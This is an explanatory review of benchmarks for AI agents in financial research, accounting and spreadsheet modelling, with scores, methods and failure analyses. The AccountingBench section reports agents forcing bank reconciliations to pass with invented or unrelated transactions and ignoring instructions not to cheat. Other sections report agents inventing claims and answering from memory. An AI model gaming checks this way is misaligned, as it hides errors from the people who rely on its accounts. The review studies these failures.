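Scores from different versions of the Finance Agent benchmark are not comparable. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led version 1.1 with 64.37%. On version 2, which has harder questions and allows less rounding error, the same model scored 51.51%. The best version 2 score by late October was 65.40%, from Gemini 4 Argon. Vals AI has since moved to version 2.1. Its *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* shows Claude Fable 5.2 in first place on 19 November 2026 with 69.47%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.56% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.85%.

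Both the new version and better models probably contributed to the rise from 65.40% to 69.47%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 9.3 points higher on version 2.1 than on version 2, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 2.3 points higher. The leading scores are very close. Inkling 2 Small came sixth with 67.54% and cost $0.18 per question, compared with $4.83 for Claude Fable 5.2.

Vals AI separately reports the share of version 2 answers that were completely right, which none of the percentages above measure. Its page lists the best result as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another, so even the best agent left something out or got something wrong in nearly half its answers.

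### Open-ended research and the effect of tools

Investors also ask broader questions, such as which companies in an industry are worth a closer look. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 220 questions, some of this kind and some simpler. (A different benchmark with the same name covers financial modelling.) The questions cover six uses, the largest of which is extracting financial data, with 32% of the questions. Others include following company results and events, screening for investment ideas, and studying industries and the wider economy.

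Former analysts and bankers wrote the questions and the rubrics, which average 52.5 criteria per question. Each question has a date, so "the latest quarter" refers to a specific quarter. Three model judges decide each criterion by majority vote, and the benchmark reports the mean criteria score.

The authors gave three models the same questions twice, once with only web search and once with the six tools from Vals AI's benchmark.

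| Model | Web search only | Finance tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.7% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 30.5% |

The finance tools more than doubled GPT-5.5's score but did not improve that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote much shorter answers than the other models. Claude Fable 5 scored highest among the models with these tools, at 49.2% in August 2026. An agent from Samaya AI, the company that built the benchmark, scored 56.0%.

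Zhang and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that the harness matters more than the model. With the same finance tools, scores ranged from 30.5% to 49.2% depending on the model, a wider range than the gap between Samaya's agent and Claude Fable 5. Samaya's agent also uses the company's own models and data, so its lead can't be credited to the harness alone. In addition, Samaya kept about 4,300 similar questions for internal development, which other companies didn't have. The comparison does show that the right tools can help some models a great deal.

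All the agents struggled with the most open-ended work, where the best score was 33% on screening for ideas and 39% on industries and the economy. One of the hardest questions requires the agent to find every biotechnology company worth over $10 billion with late-stage trial results due in 2025, rank them by how much analysts disagree about the share price, and then examine the top company's share price movements and institutional shareholders. If the agent misses a company in the first step, the ranking may be wrong but will still look complete. Some of the low scores may be unfair, however, because two analysts can produce different but equally good lists, and the criteria reflect only one.

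Agents also miss evidence when they try to open web pages from memory instead of searching for them. Claude Fable 5 did this for 26.7% of the pages it tried to open. These attempts failed more often than those that followed a search, either because the model had made up the address or because the site blocked access.

### Checking for invented claims

A fluent research report can contain statements that the agent never looked up. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) checks for these in answers to 230 requests taken from real use, 189 of them in Chinese. It tests 18 combinations of model and harness.

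The method splits each answer into factual claims. For each claim, a model first checks whether anything the agent retrieved or calculated supports it, not counting the agent's own reasoning. The model then checks whether the claim is true, looking for more sources if needed. A claim counts as invented only if it lacks that support and outside evidence contradicts it.

Both stages are necessary because unsupported claims are often true. Depending on the agent, 43% to 91% of the claims that would otherwise have counted as invented were correct. A wrong figure copied from a website doesn't count as invented, because the claim has support, but it can still lower the quality score.

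Agents invented between 0.03% and 2.38% of their claims. Because a report contains many claims, the share of answers with at least one invented claim was higher, ranging from 0.9% to 47.0%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in a harness called Pi, would have ranked first without the audit, but it dropped to fourth because 42% of its answers contained an invented claim. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness rose from fifth to first, with a quality score of 89.20 out of 100. The auditing model disagreed with human experts on about 8% of the verdicts they checked at each stage, so small differences between agents mean little.

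Average quality fell as tasks became more complex, from 89.44 on direct retrieval to 86.68, 82.63 and then 79.18 on the most complex tasks. The share of answers with an invented claim rose from 12.2% on direct retrieval to 19.6% on the most complex tasks. The direct retrieval quality score is a rough estimate because it covers only ten tasks, but quality also fell across the other three levels.

These scores are much higher than those on FrontierFinance, probably because the criteria are less demanding. A language model wrote them from the question alone, whereas the criteria in FrontierFinance include dozens of specific facts that experts expected to see. A score of 79 here doesn't mean that an analyst would accept 79% of the work.

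Agents' most common reasoning problem was failing to explain how an event affects profits or share prices, which accounted for 46% of the reasoning requirements they didn't meet. The agent that wrongly explained the fall in Netflix's share purchases made a similar mistake. Agents also sometimes contradicted their own evidence. When asked about the toy company Pop Mart, Kimi K3 retrieved data showing that the company's shares were down about 17% for the year but reported that they were up 16.6%.

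Some agents often answered without looking for evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 made no recorded tool calls for 56.5% of its answers in the Codex harness, compared with 5.7% in Pi. Yet its average quality scores were similar, at 83.13 in Codex and 84.92 in Pi. A manager who looked only at these scores would not know that the agent in Codex was answering more than half the questions from memory.

The same pattern appeared when Zhou and colleagues compared three models in three harnesses. The choice of harness explained 28.6% of the variation in how many claims were true but unsupported, while the model explained 8.8%. For answer quality, the harness explained 2.4% of the variation and the model 3.7%. On this evidence, the harness affects whether an agent can back up its answer more than it affects how good the answer looks.

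### Questions about a company's own accounts

Finance staff also need answers from internal records. *FORCE-Bench* (Pauli, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 questions about invoices, payments and balances in a fictional company's accounting system. One is how much the customer Birch Company owed on 2 March 2026. The other 151 questions concern public companies, and 25 of those require a full company profile.

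A question about the accounting system has a definite answer, so a judge can compare the agent's figures with the records. The figures must also be for the right date. If the question asks for the balance on 2 March, an agent that reports today's balance may be wrong even though the figure comes from the system. The agent must also link to the record it used. For questions about public companies, the judge doesn't score accuracy, because data providers define ratios differently and the figures keep changing. Instead, the judge checks whether the answer is based on sources.

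Microsoft employees report that the company's own finance agent was more reliable than general-purpose agents. Their test uses Microsoft's accounting software, and Microsoft experts helped write the criteria, which the team revised after seeing answers from real models. The result is weak evidence that Microsoft's product is better until others repeat the test, which they can do because Microsoft has published the questions, criteria and code.

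### What citations help a reader catch

Research answers can fail because evidence is missing, a calculation is wrong, or the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. Citations are most useful against missing evidence. Readers can see when a figure has no source, and they can open a link to check whether the cited source contains the figure. But citations only cover what the agent put in its answer, so they don't help readers notice a company missing from a list or a document the agent never opened, such as the addendum in the law-firm task.

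A citation helps a reader catch a wrong calculation only if the answer also shows the numbers used. The Netflix answer lists all six monthly figures, so a reader can repeat the sum in a minute. One of the model answers in FORCE-Bench is much harder to check. It gives Caterpillar's average ratio of long-term debt to equity over three years as 1.42 and cites the company's "Quarterly Earnings & Form 10-K Filings". It doesn't give the filing dates or any of the debt and equity figures, so a reader would have to do the calculation from scratch.

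Citations help least when the figures are right but the conclusion is wrong. In the retailer example, the link opens a page with the sales figures the agent used, and the reader will notice the mistake only by checking which months they cover. A citation can make this kind of error more convincing. The two filings cited in the Netflix answer confirm the number of shares bought, but a reader who checked both could still believe that higher prices were the main reason for the fall.

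## Closing the books

Each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so an agent that leaves a mistake in March's accounts starts April with wrong figures. AccountingBench, a benchmark Penrose published in July 2025, measured how much these carried-over mistakes matter over a year.

### A year of closes at one company

Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes results from an experiment in which AI agents closed the books of a software company with millions of dollars in revenue. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the human accountant's. As the year went on, overall balances drifted more than 15% from the accountant's, a difference of about half a million dollars.

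Members of Penrose's team explained the set-up in a discussion on the forum Hacker News that the site frontpage reproduces. The agents could query the company's records, run Python code and write their own tools. The ledger already contained eight months of transactions, so an agent could look up how the company had treated similar items. Claude and Grok 4 performed about as well as accountants for the first few months and then got worse.

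The first month was easier partly because its opening balances were correct. In later months, an agent might find that the ledger's opening balance for a bank account differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. The agents tended to do nothing about such a gap or to make one quick pass through the transactions without removing duplicates, so the next month started from even worse figures.

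The amount of text the agents had to process can't be the whole explanation, because the team cleared each agent's context every month and let it look up its earlier decisions, accruals and comments.

The models in this test are now well over a year old. Penrose ran each experiment three times and charted the run with the highest final accuracy, so a typical run was probably worse than the published curve. But the team deliberately gave the agents little structure, and expected them to do considerably better in a more rigid harness.

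### Wrong categories and forced balances

In one error, Claude recorded a payment to the hosting company Vercel as a software subscription. Hosting is a direct cost of running an online product, while a subscription to office software is overhead. If a company has $100,000 of monthly revenue and its only direct cost is $10,000 of hosting, its gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) is 90%. Recording the hosting as overhead raises the reported margin to 100%. The error doesn't change net profit or the bank balance, so a bank reconciliation won't reveal it.

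The mistake can also spread to later months, because Penrose told the agents to follow the patterns of past months when they categorised transactions. That is sensible advice as long as the past months are right. Once Vercel has been recorded under subscriptions, an agent that follows the earlier entry would put it there again.

A commenter on frontpage objected that no accountant can be expected to know what Vercel is without asking. The team replied that the eight months of history included hosting costs in the correct category, and that the agents often, but not always, followed these examples.

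The more serious problem was that some agents forced failed checks to pass. Each month, the agent had to reconcile the ledger with the bank statements. The two can differ for good reasons, such as a card payout that reaches the bank a few days after month-end, so the agent had to identify the transactions that explained any difference. Some agents instead made the figures agree by inventing transactions or bringing in unrelated ones. One agent, after struggling with plus and minus signs, wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference."

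Suppose a company starts March with $100,000 in the bank, receives $50,000 from customers and pays $30,000 in costs. The agent records one $20,000 customer payment twice and then invents a $20,000 cost to make the ledger match the bank.

| March accounts | Cash in ledger | Cash at bank | Income | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $120,000 | $120,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
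| One payment recorded twice | $140,000 | $120,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Invented cost added | $120,000 | $120,000 | $70,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |

The final version passes the bank check and shows the right profit, but it overstates income by 40% and costs by two-thirds. April's opening cash is also correct, so nobody has an obvious reason to look at March again.

The team had told the agents not to cheat the checks. This reduced the cheating at first, but the agents eventually ignored the instruction. Human bookkeepers sometimes cheat checks too, using what accountants call a plug entry. This is no safer when a person does it, but an employer can at least ask that person what the entry was for.

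### The APEX-Accounting tasks

Every task in APEX-Accounting, the Mercor and Ramp benchmark, starts from files that experts prepared, so an agent's mistake in one task can't affect the next. The benchmark therefore tests the separate jobs within a close. It can't show whether newer models would still drift over a year, as the models in Penrose's test did.

The tasks are of four types. The table gives the best mean criteria score on each type in July 2026.

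| Type | What the agent has to do | Tasks | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | Compare two records and explain or correct the differences | 61 | 59.4% |
| Data entry | Post or update journal entries, bills and invoices | 26 | 58.6% |
| Variance analysis | Compare results with a budget or earlier period and explain the changes | 28 | 57.2% |
| Schedules and accruals | Build supporting schedules, calculate accruals and carry the balances into the close | 45 | 51.0% |

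Claude Fable 5 had the best score on every type of task except variance analysis, where Muse Spark 1.1 was slightly ahead. Benchek and colleagues attribute the low scores on the hardest type, schedules and accruals, to the number of steps and the judgement involved. The amount of material doesn't explain them, because this type has the fewest criteria and needs the fewest files per task.

Each fictional company has its own accounts, sources of revenue and balances from earlier periods, and its tasks draw on 73 different files on average. The accountant says what they want but not how to do it. In the public sample, the law firm's records include 90 files, among them 21 invoices from contract attorneys and a year of statements for each of two bank accounts. The benchmark covers only bookkeeping and the monthly close, not tax, audit, reports for outsiders, groups of companies or work in several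 currencies.

Benchek and colleagues ran nine models eight times on each of the 160 tasks. These were the results for the top four in July 2026:

| Model | Mean criteria score | Solved on a single attempt | Solved at least once in eight (pass@8) | Solved all eight times (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
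| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |

Claude Fable 5 solved about 32 tasks at least once but only three of them every time. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent model, but by only about one task.

Ninety-three of the tasks (58%) were never fully solved by any model, despite up to 72 attempts at each. But at least one model earned some credit on more than 95% of the tasks, according to Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026) in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*.

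The models also succeeded on different tasks. Together they solved 67 tasks at least once, about twice as many as any single model. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 18 tasks that Claude Fable 5 never solved, and Claude Fable 5 solved 16 that Muse Spark 1.1 never did.

Kern and colleagues overstate what the score means when they write that the best models complete just over half of the work that a professional would. A model that meets half the criteria may still miss the most important parts of the work.

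### The law firm's missing $23,500

In the law-firm task described earlier, the agent missed $23,500 of contract attorney fees because it never opened the addendum that made them recoverable. Hard costs, which the firm pays to outsiders for a particular client, belong in asset account 1300 if the client will repay them. Soft costs, such as photocopying, are expenses. Three of the 24 criteria only require the agent to report that account 1300 is zero in the firm's list of advances, zero in the general ledger, and therefore the same in both.

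The agent also matched $29,400.00 of client money held in trust, $47,587.09 in the firm's case-management software and a $45,000.00 settlement. None of these comparisons could show whether the firm had put the contract attorney fees in the right account, because that depended on the addendum.

Partway through, the agent wrote comments in its code about whether supplier bills included costs that the firm had expensed but should have recorded as assets. This was the right question, but the comments were about two other clients, Meadowbrook and Ferndale, whose files were elsewhere. The error was in the Whitfield case, whose bills the agent had already found. To correct it, the agent needed to debit account 1300 by $23,500 and credit the same amount to account 5000, the expense account the firm had used.

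The agent concluded that the ledger needed no adjustment, "pending review" of the Meadowbrook and Ferndale records. A reviewer who followed that advice would have looked in the wrong place. Benchek and colleagues classify the main failure as incomplete information gathering, and the agent's reliance on the zero balance as a secondary reasoning failure.

### Why the best models fail

Most failures by the leading models were of a different kind. Benchek and colleagues sampled 74 low-scoring runs from the top three models. Accounting experts helped list the types of failure and checked that the errors were real. A language model then assigned each run to a type.

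| Main failure | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Muse Spark 1.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 19 | 21 | 13 | 53 |
| Gathering information | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Following instructions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Planning and self-correction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Using tools | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs | 24 | 28 | 22 | 74 |

Reasoning failures accounted for 79% of Claude Fable 5's runs in the sample, 75% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 59% of Muse Spark 1.1's. None of the 74 runs was classified as a calculation mistake, although that was one of the listed failure types. In 22 runs, the agent drew a wrong conclusion from non-numerical information, such as a contract or a policy. In another 16, it understood the data but filtered, combined or totalled it incorrectly. In seven, it reached a correct result but later dropped or contradicted it.

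In one example, Claude Fable 5 reached a wrong conclusion about a $15,000 donation. Nonprofit organisations keep restricted gifts separate from money they can spend freely, and releasing this gift required the donor's written authorisation. The model found a report from the programme director, treated it as the donor's authorisation and released the money. Such an entry moves $15,000 from the restricted category to the unrestricted one. Debits still equal credits and the bank balance doesn't change, but the books now overstate how much the organisation is free to spend.

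In a task using hotel data, GPT-5.6 Sol subtracted out-of-order rooms from the denominator, which was supposed to be a fixed number of room-nights. For example, if a hotel spreads a $30,000 cost over 3,000 room-nights, the cost is $10 per room-night. Removing 200 out-of-order room-nights raises it to $10.71. The subtraction seems reasonable and the division is correct, so someone has to know the hotel's rule to see the error.

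Different models sometimes made the same mistake. On a task about a new tenant, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reported the floor area of the new lease as the total for the whole business. On a manufacturing task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 used the same source and posted the same kind of incorrect cost difference. Two models that agree may both be wrong, which limits the value of using one to check the other.

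Because of these results, Benchek and colleagues expect progress to come mainly from better models. Their tests of a specialised harness and larger budgets (discussed in a later section) partly support this. But the failure analysis covers only low-scoring runs. It leaves out near misses, such as a run that met 12 of 13 criteria but still failed the task, and these may have different causes. The analysis also gives each run only one main label, although in the law-firm run a search failure led directly to a reasoning failure.

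### Later scores and a comparison with junior accountants

By late November 2026, the best score on APEX-Accounting had reached 71.5%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Gemini 4 Argon first, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%. The margin of error is nearly five points either way, so these three are too close to rank. According to Mercor, the best models still complete only a small share of tasks in full on the first try.

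The cut from 160 tasks to 100 could account for part of the rise since July. Claude Fable 5 averaged 56.4% over the original 160 tasks. If it had averaged 45% on 60 of them, removing those 60 would have raised its score to about 63%. Changing the tasks can also affect models differently. On the ten public law-firm tasks, which come from the easiest of the companies, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.5 points higher than on the main benchmark in July, while Muse Spark 1.1 scored 0.2 points lower. To measure progress since July, Mercor would have to run old and new models on the same tasks with the same grading rules.

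None of these scores shows how well an ordinary accountant would do, so in October Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to work on simplified versions of the tasks without AI. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that the accountants scored about 37% on average, with accuracy ranging from 0% to about 90%. Most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time.

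Models have improved quickly on these tasks. In the same comparison, GPT-4o, from 2024, scored close to zero. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%.

This is important evidence that the low pass rates do not prove agents are worse than people. Claude Opus 5 did better work on the simplified tasks than any of the 12 accountants. But the study used only four tasks, which Barton describes as well defined and of medium length, while much of the difficulty in the full benchmark is in finding the files and choosing the method. Twenty successes also don't rule out occasional failures, since an agent that succeeds 86% of the time would get 20 in a row about 5% of the time.

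The experts who re-solved 20 of the full tasks matched the official answer on 19, so the juniors aren't the highest standard either. The tasks may be manageable for experienced accountants but difficult for beginners, which would explain both results.

### Sorting transactions and closing a month

*The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), from the accounting software company DualEntry, is a simpler test. It has 101 questions in eight categories of 12 or 13 each: sorting transactions into accounts, writing journal entries, supplier bills, customer invoices, bank reconciliation, financial reporting, the month-end close and general accounting knowledge. A program marks each answer right or wrong. The questions come with a list of accounts and a little background, so an agent doesn't have to search a company's files.

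The best score has risen quickly. DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* reports a top score of 66% among 19 models in an early round. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 79.2%. For the latest round, dated 27 August 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (Abaza, 2026) reports 84.2% for Grok 4.5 and 83.2% for both GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5, a difference of one question out of 101.

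Some of the changes are hard to attribute to better models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.6% on the May leaderboard and 80.2% in August, a difference of 42 questions. The prompts, settings or questions may have changed. Abaza points out that Claude Opus 4.6 beat the newer Claude Opus 5, which scored 72.3%, and concludes that newer versions aren't always better at accounting. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because Claude Opus 4.6's own score more than doubled between May and August. Claude Opus 5 answered everything correctly in Mercor's comparison with junior accountants, so its apparent skill depends heavily on the test.

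In April 2026, ERP News reported that models scored over 90% in the categories for sorting transactions and writing journal entries, but did significantly worse on more complex work such as the month-end close. Each category has only 12 or 13 questions, so a score above 90% means at most one wrong answer, and the exact percentages mean little. A large drop is still informative, and it fits the low scores for schedules and accruals in APEX-Accounting.

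Even sorting transactions is harder in a real company than in a short test. Public Accountant describes a 2025 study by Digits, another accounting software company, which used 17,792 real transactions from more than 100 small businesses. None of the 19 general-purpose models sorted more than 70% of them correctly. One reason is that payments to the same supplier can belong in different accounts. An Uber ride might be ordinary travel when an employee pays with a company card, but a direct cost when the business uses Uber to serve its customers.

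Models have improved since then. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports that the leading models did better than outsourced accountants in a test on 2,000 transactions from four businesses. An independent panel of accountants set the correct answers, but Digits ran the test and sells a competing product.

Unlike sorting transactions that are already in the records, closing the books often depends on a transaction that isn't there. Suppose an accountant estimates December's electricity at $900 and records it as an accrual. When the actual bill arrives in January for $940, the accountant has to record it and reverse the $900 estimate, so that January shows only the $40 difference. An agent that sorts the bill correctly as electricity but doesn't reverse the estimate would get full marks for that bill in a test of sorting, even though the company would record $1,840 of expense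 for $940 of electricity.

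## Building financial models

People keep changing a financial model after its builder hands it over. When a private equity firm considers buying a company, an analyst builds a workbook that forecasts the company's profits, cash and debts and estimates the return on the purchase. Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) explain in *MBABench* that the analyst's managers then dispute the assumptions and try out their own, often to a tight deadline, before the client's staff do the same. An agent that builds such a workbook has to get the figures right and make them easy for others to check and change.

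### What a reviewer needs from a workbook

One task that Yen and colleagues use, taken from a 2015 modelling competition, is to model the purchase of a fictional company, Macrohard, with interest at 6.5% for ten years. Suppose the buyer borrows $10 million, so a year's interest is $650,000, and a manager wants to see the effect of a 7% rate. In a well-built workbook, the manager changes one cell, interest rises to $700,000, and formulas update profit, cash and the expected return. If the analyst typed 0.065 into the interest formula, the assumptions sheet will show 7% but interest will still be calculated at 6.5%, with no warning from Excel.

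The same thing happens if the rate appears in two cells and the manager changes only one, so modellers keep each assumption in one place. They also calculate the timeline from one starting date. If the purchase slips by three months, the analyst can change that date and every period moves with it.

Modellers fill most of a workbook by copying formulas, which creates another risk. When a modeller copies a formula one column to the right, a reference to cell B4 becomes C4. The modeller wants this for sales, which change every year, but not for a tax rate stored only in B4. Writing the reference as $B$4 keeps it from changing. If the modeller forgets the dollar signs, the copied formula uses whatever is in C4 as the tax rate.

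Professional modellers also use the same formula across a whole row, so a reviewer only has to check it once. *SpreadsheetArena* (2026), a study in which people voted between pairs of AI-built workbooks, lists this "one row, one formula" rule among the field's established practices. By convention, typed-in numbers are blue and formulas are black, so a blue number in the middle of a black row shows that someone has overwritten a formula.

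A long calculation is easier to review in steps. Yen and colleagues show two ways to calculate a company's total expenses from its debt, interest rate and cash balance, one using a single long formula and the other using several labelled rows. Both give the same result, but only the labelled rows let a manager see whether the interest looks reasonable before it goes into the total.

Correct answers can hide serious flaws. In one task that Yen and colleagues describe, Claude had to add up four quarters of results for each date but selected a range that was one quarter off. The quarterly figures were so similar that the final answer still matched the official one. In a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows, Claude calculated the results outside the spreadsheet and pasted them in. The numbers were correct, but a reviewer couldn't trace them and they wouldn't update if an assumption changed.

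### The MBABench-2.0 results

Yen and colleagues took their tasks from two modelling competitions and a training course. The 101 tasks in MBABench-2.0 are new and cover 16 types of model, including company valuations, budgets, loan schedules, bond pricing and comparisons of renting and buying a home. The benchmark rates 30 of the tasks Medium-Hard and 20 Hard.

Each agent gets a workbook with instructions, up to several hundred assumptions, a list of questions with blank answer cells, and sometimes extra data. It also gets "house standards", a short guide like those firms give their staff, with rules such as entering costs as negative numbers. It doesn't see the 129 criteria. Poeltl and colleagues tested over 20 agents, combining eight models with four kinds of harness. The roughly 2,000 attempts cost more than $57,000, or about $28 each.

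The top agent in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 16% of the tasks. With one attempt per task, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. Many agents with weaker models or harnesses passed none.

The agents did much better when graded only on their answers. The top agents solved most of the Easy tasks, and the most accurate agent got every answer right on 59% of the tasks rated Medium or harder and on 45% of the Hard ones. No agent passed more than 16% of the tasks overall, so at least seven in ten of the most accurate agent's numerically correct workbooks must have failed on other criteria.

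Even with every answer correct, a workbook can fail only a few criteria at each level of importance.

| Importance | Criteria | Failures allowed | Example of a criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra important | 12 | 1 | No typed-in numbers inside formulas |
| Highly important | 41 | 2 | Each assumption defined only once |
| Important | 52 | 3 | Negative numbers in parentheses |
| Not absolutely crucial | 24 | 2 | Zeros shown as dashes |

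Assume that all 129 criteria apply and that an agent's answers are correct. If the agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting each of the other criteria, it would stay within the four limits about 39% of the time. With a 90% chance, it would do so about 2% of the time. Small improvements in quality could therefore raise the pass rate greatly.

The limits also make some failures look harsh, because a workbook with perfect calculations can fail for three minor flaws, such as zeros shown as digits, columns that are too wide and a cursor left in the wrong cell. The benchmark's own reference solutions might not pass. Poeltl and colleagues built them to supply correct answers and didn't grade them on the other criteria, and they note that the solutions may lack documentation or formatting that the house standards require. The 16% figure therefore measures how often an agent gets the numbers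 right and also meets a strict house style. Some of the other 84% of workbooks would still be useful to an analyst willing to tidy them up.

### Why an unchanged workbook scores 50%

An agent can earn about half the benchmark's partial credit by returning the workbook unchanged, because many criteria concern format and structure, and a criterion counts as met unless the grader finds a mistake. A workbook with no model in it has no formula errors, hidden sheets, merged cells or links to other files, and it already contains the experts' labelled assumptions. Poeltl and colleagues reduced the weight of nine criteria that an agent can largely meet by keeping or restating this material, but kept them in the score.

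Workbooks with wrong answers can also get high scores. Answering every question correctly carries more weight than any other criterion, but it is worth only 10.4% of the total, so a workbook that met all the other criteria would score almost 90%. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code at its highest effort setting, averaged 90.1, although no agent passed more than 16% of the tasks. The partial score is useful mainly for ranking agents that never pass.

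### A company modelled day by day

DayMonthYear, one of the Medium-Hard tasks, combines simple steps into a difficult whole. The agent has to forecast a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow for each of 3,653 days, then value the company from its monthly cash flows and answer 130 questions. Poeltl and colleagues estimate that a modeller with at least three years' experience would need about nine hours.

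The three statements must agree every day. If the agent leaves a $100 expense out of the cash flow on the first day, cash is $100 too high from that day on. Monthly and yearly figures must also come from the daily ones. A cost of $100 a day is $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February, so an agent that divides the annual $36,500 by 12 gets both months wrong, at $3,041.67 each.

Some costs are harder to model because the instructions give them as a daily average, but the company incurs them only from Monday to Friday. A cost that averages $100 a day comes to $700 a week, so the agent must record $140 on each weekday. If it records $100 instead, the weekly total is only $500. The table applies these rules to 2027, ignoring public holidays.

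| Period in 2027 | Weekdays | Correct cost at $140 per weekday | Cost if charged at $100 per weekday | Missing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 21 | $2,940 | $2,100 | $840 |
| February | 20 | $2,800 | $2,000 | $800 |
| Full year | 261 | $36,540 | $26,100 | $10,440 |

The mistake removes 29% of the cost, which raises profit and cash, and therefore the company's estimated value. The balance sheet can still balance because the same wrong cost goes into all three statements.

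The valuation also depends on the date. Excel's NPV function, which adds up discounted cash flows, gives the company's value on 31 December 2026, but the task requires its value on 20 July 2027, 201 days later. At a discount rate of 10%, a company worth $100 million on the first date would be worth about $105.4 million on the second, ignoring any cash paid out in between. If the agent forgets this adjustment, its valuation will be about 5% too low but still look reasonable.

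The most difficult step is a circular calculation. The discount rate is the weighted average cost of capital (WACC), a blend of the returns that lenders and shareholders require. The weights depend on how much of the company's value belongs to each group. But the agent can't know the value of the shareholders' stake, the equity, until it has discounted the cash flows, for which it needs the WACC:

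WACC = E/(D + E) × shareholders' return + D/(D + E) × after-tax cost of debt

E is the value of the equity and D is the debt. The usual solution is to guess E, calculate the WACC and the company's value, and repeat the calculation with the new E until the guessed and calculated values of E agree. In an example from Poeltl and colleagues, an agent guesses an E of $60 million, gets $80 million, and stops without repeating the calculation.

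To see how large the error could be, suppose the company has $40 million of debt, shareholders require 12%, debt costs 5% after tax, and the company generates $11.04 million a year forever. Its total value is $11.04 million divided by the WACC, and its equity is worth that total minus the debt.

| Round | Equity assumed | WACC | Equity calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.0 million | 9.20% | $80.0 million |
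| 2 | $80.0 million | 9.67% | $74.2 million |
| 3 | $74.2 million | 9.55% | $75.6 million |
| 4 | $75.6 million | 9.58% | $75.3 million |

After four rounds, the equity value settles at about $75.3 million. The agent that stopped after the first round overvalued it by $4.7 million, or 6%. A reviewer can catch this error by comparing the equity value used in the WACC with the one the model produces, if the workbook shows both.

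On this task, seven agents reported share capital and related paid-in funds of $933.6 million when asked how much cash had moved. The correct answer was $26.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol, working through OpenAI's Excel add-in, built the daily balance sheet incorrectly, which put cash off by about $47 million, and also got the circular WACC calculation wrong. Kimi K3 built a monthly model with 120 periods instead of the daily one.

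Only Claude Fable 5.1, in Anthropic's Cowork product, answered all 130 questions correctly. It still failed overall because its workbook failed two of the "ultra important" criteria, one more than allowed. The agent had typed in the dates and built the financial model for exactly ten years, so extending it or moving the start date would take manual work. The financial model also broke when key inputs changed substantially. The criterion's examples of such changes include halving revenue and moving the valuation date by a year.

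The model would have given a client the right value on 20 July 2027, but the client couldn't easily update it the next year or trust it to show what happens in a severe downturn. Poeltl and colleagues found fixed timelines in the workbooks of 11 of the 14 agents that worked on this task outside the team's own harness.

### Why agents get the answers wrong

Poeltl and colleagues examined every workbook with at least one wrong answer and sorted them by cause.

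| Main cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying staff their full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Repaying debt only from cash while an agreed credit line went unused |
| Failed delivery or technical fault | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Implementation error | 11% | Modelling 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
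| Missing sense check | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100% |

An agent misreads the instructions when it applies a different rule from the one they give. Poor judgement means breaking a rule that the instructions leave out because an experienced analyst would already know it. For example, some agents compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget that excluded it. Suppose the budget is $480,000 and the actual gross profit is $460,000, or $500,000 with other operating income included. An agent that uses the $500,000 reports that the company beat its budget by $20,000 when it fell short by $20,000, even though the subtraction is correct and both figures come from the right company and period.

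Stronger agents' errors have a different mix of causes. Of the inaccurate workbooks from the 12 agents built on Claude and GPT models, 85% were due to misreading and poor judgement, and 13% to errors in building or delivering the financial model. For the eight agents built on Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen models, the figures were 52% and 47%. Poeltl and colleagues conclude that stronger agents make far fewer errors in building and delivering a financial model, but no fewer errors of misreading or judgement.

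The errors that remain in stronger agents' workbooks are harder to find. Blank answers and error messages are obvious to anyone who opens the file. A stronger agent is more likely to produce a workbook that is complete and calculates without errors but answers a slightly different question from the one the client asked. A reviewer has to go back to the instructions to notice the difference. Similarly, in the low-scoring runs on accounting tasks that Benchek and colleagues examined, most failures were in reasoning and none were in arithmetic.

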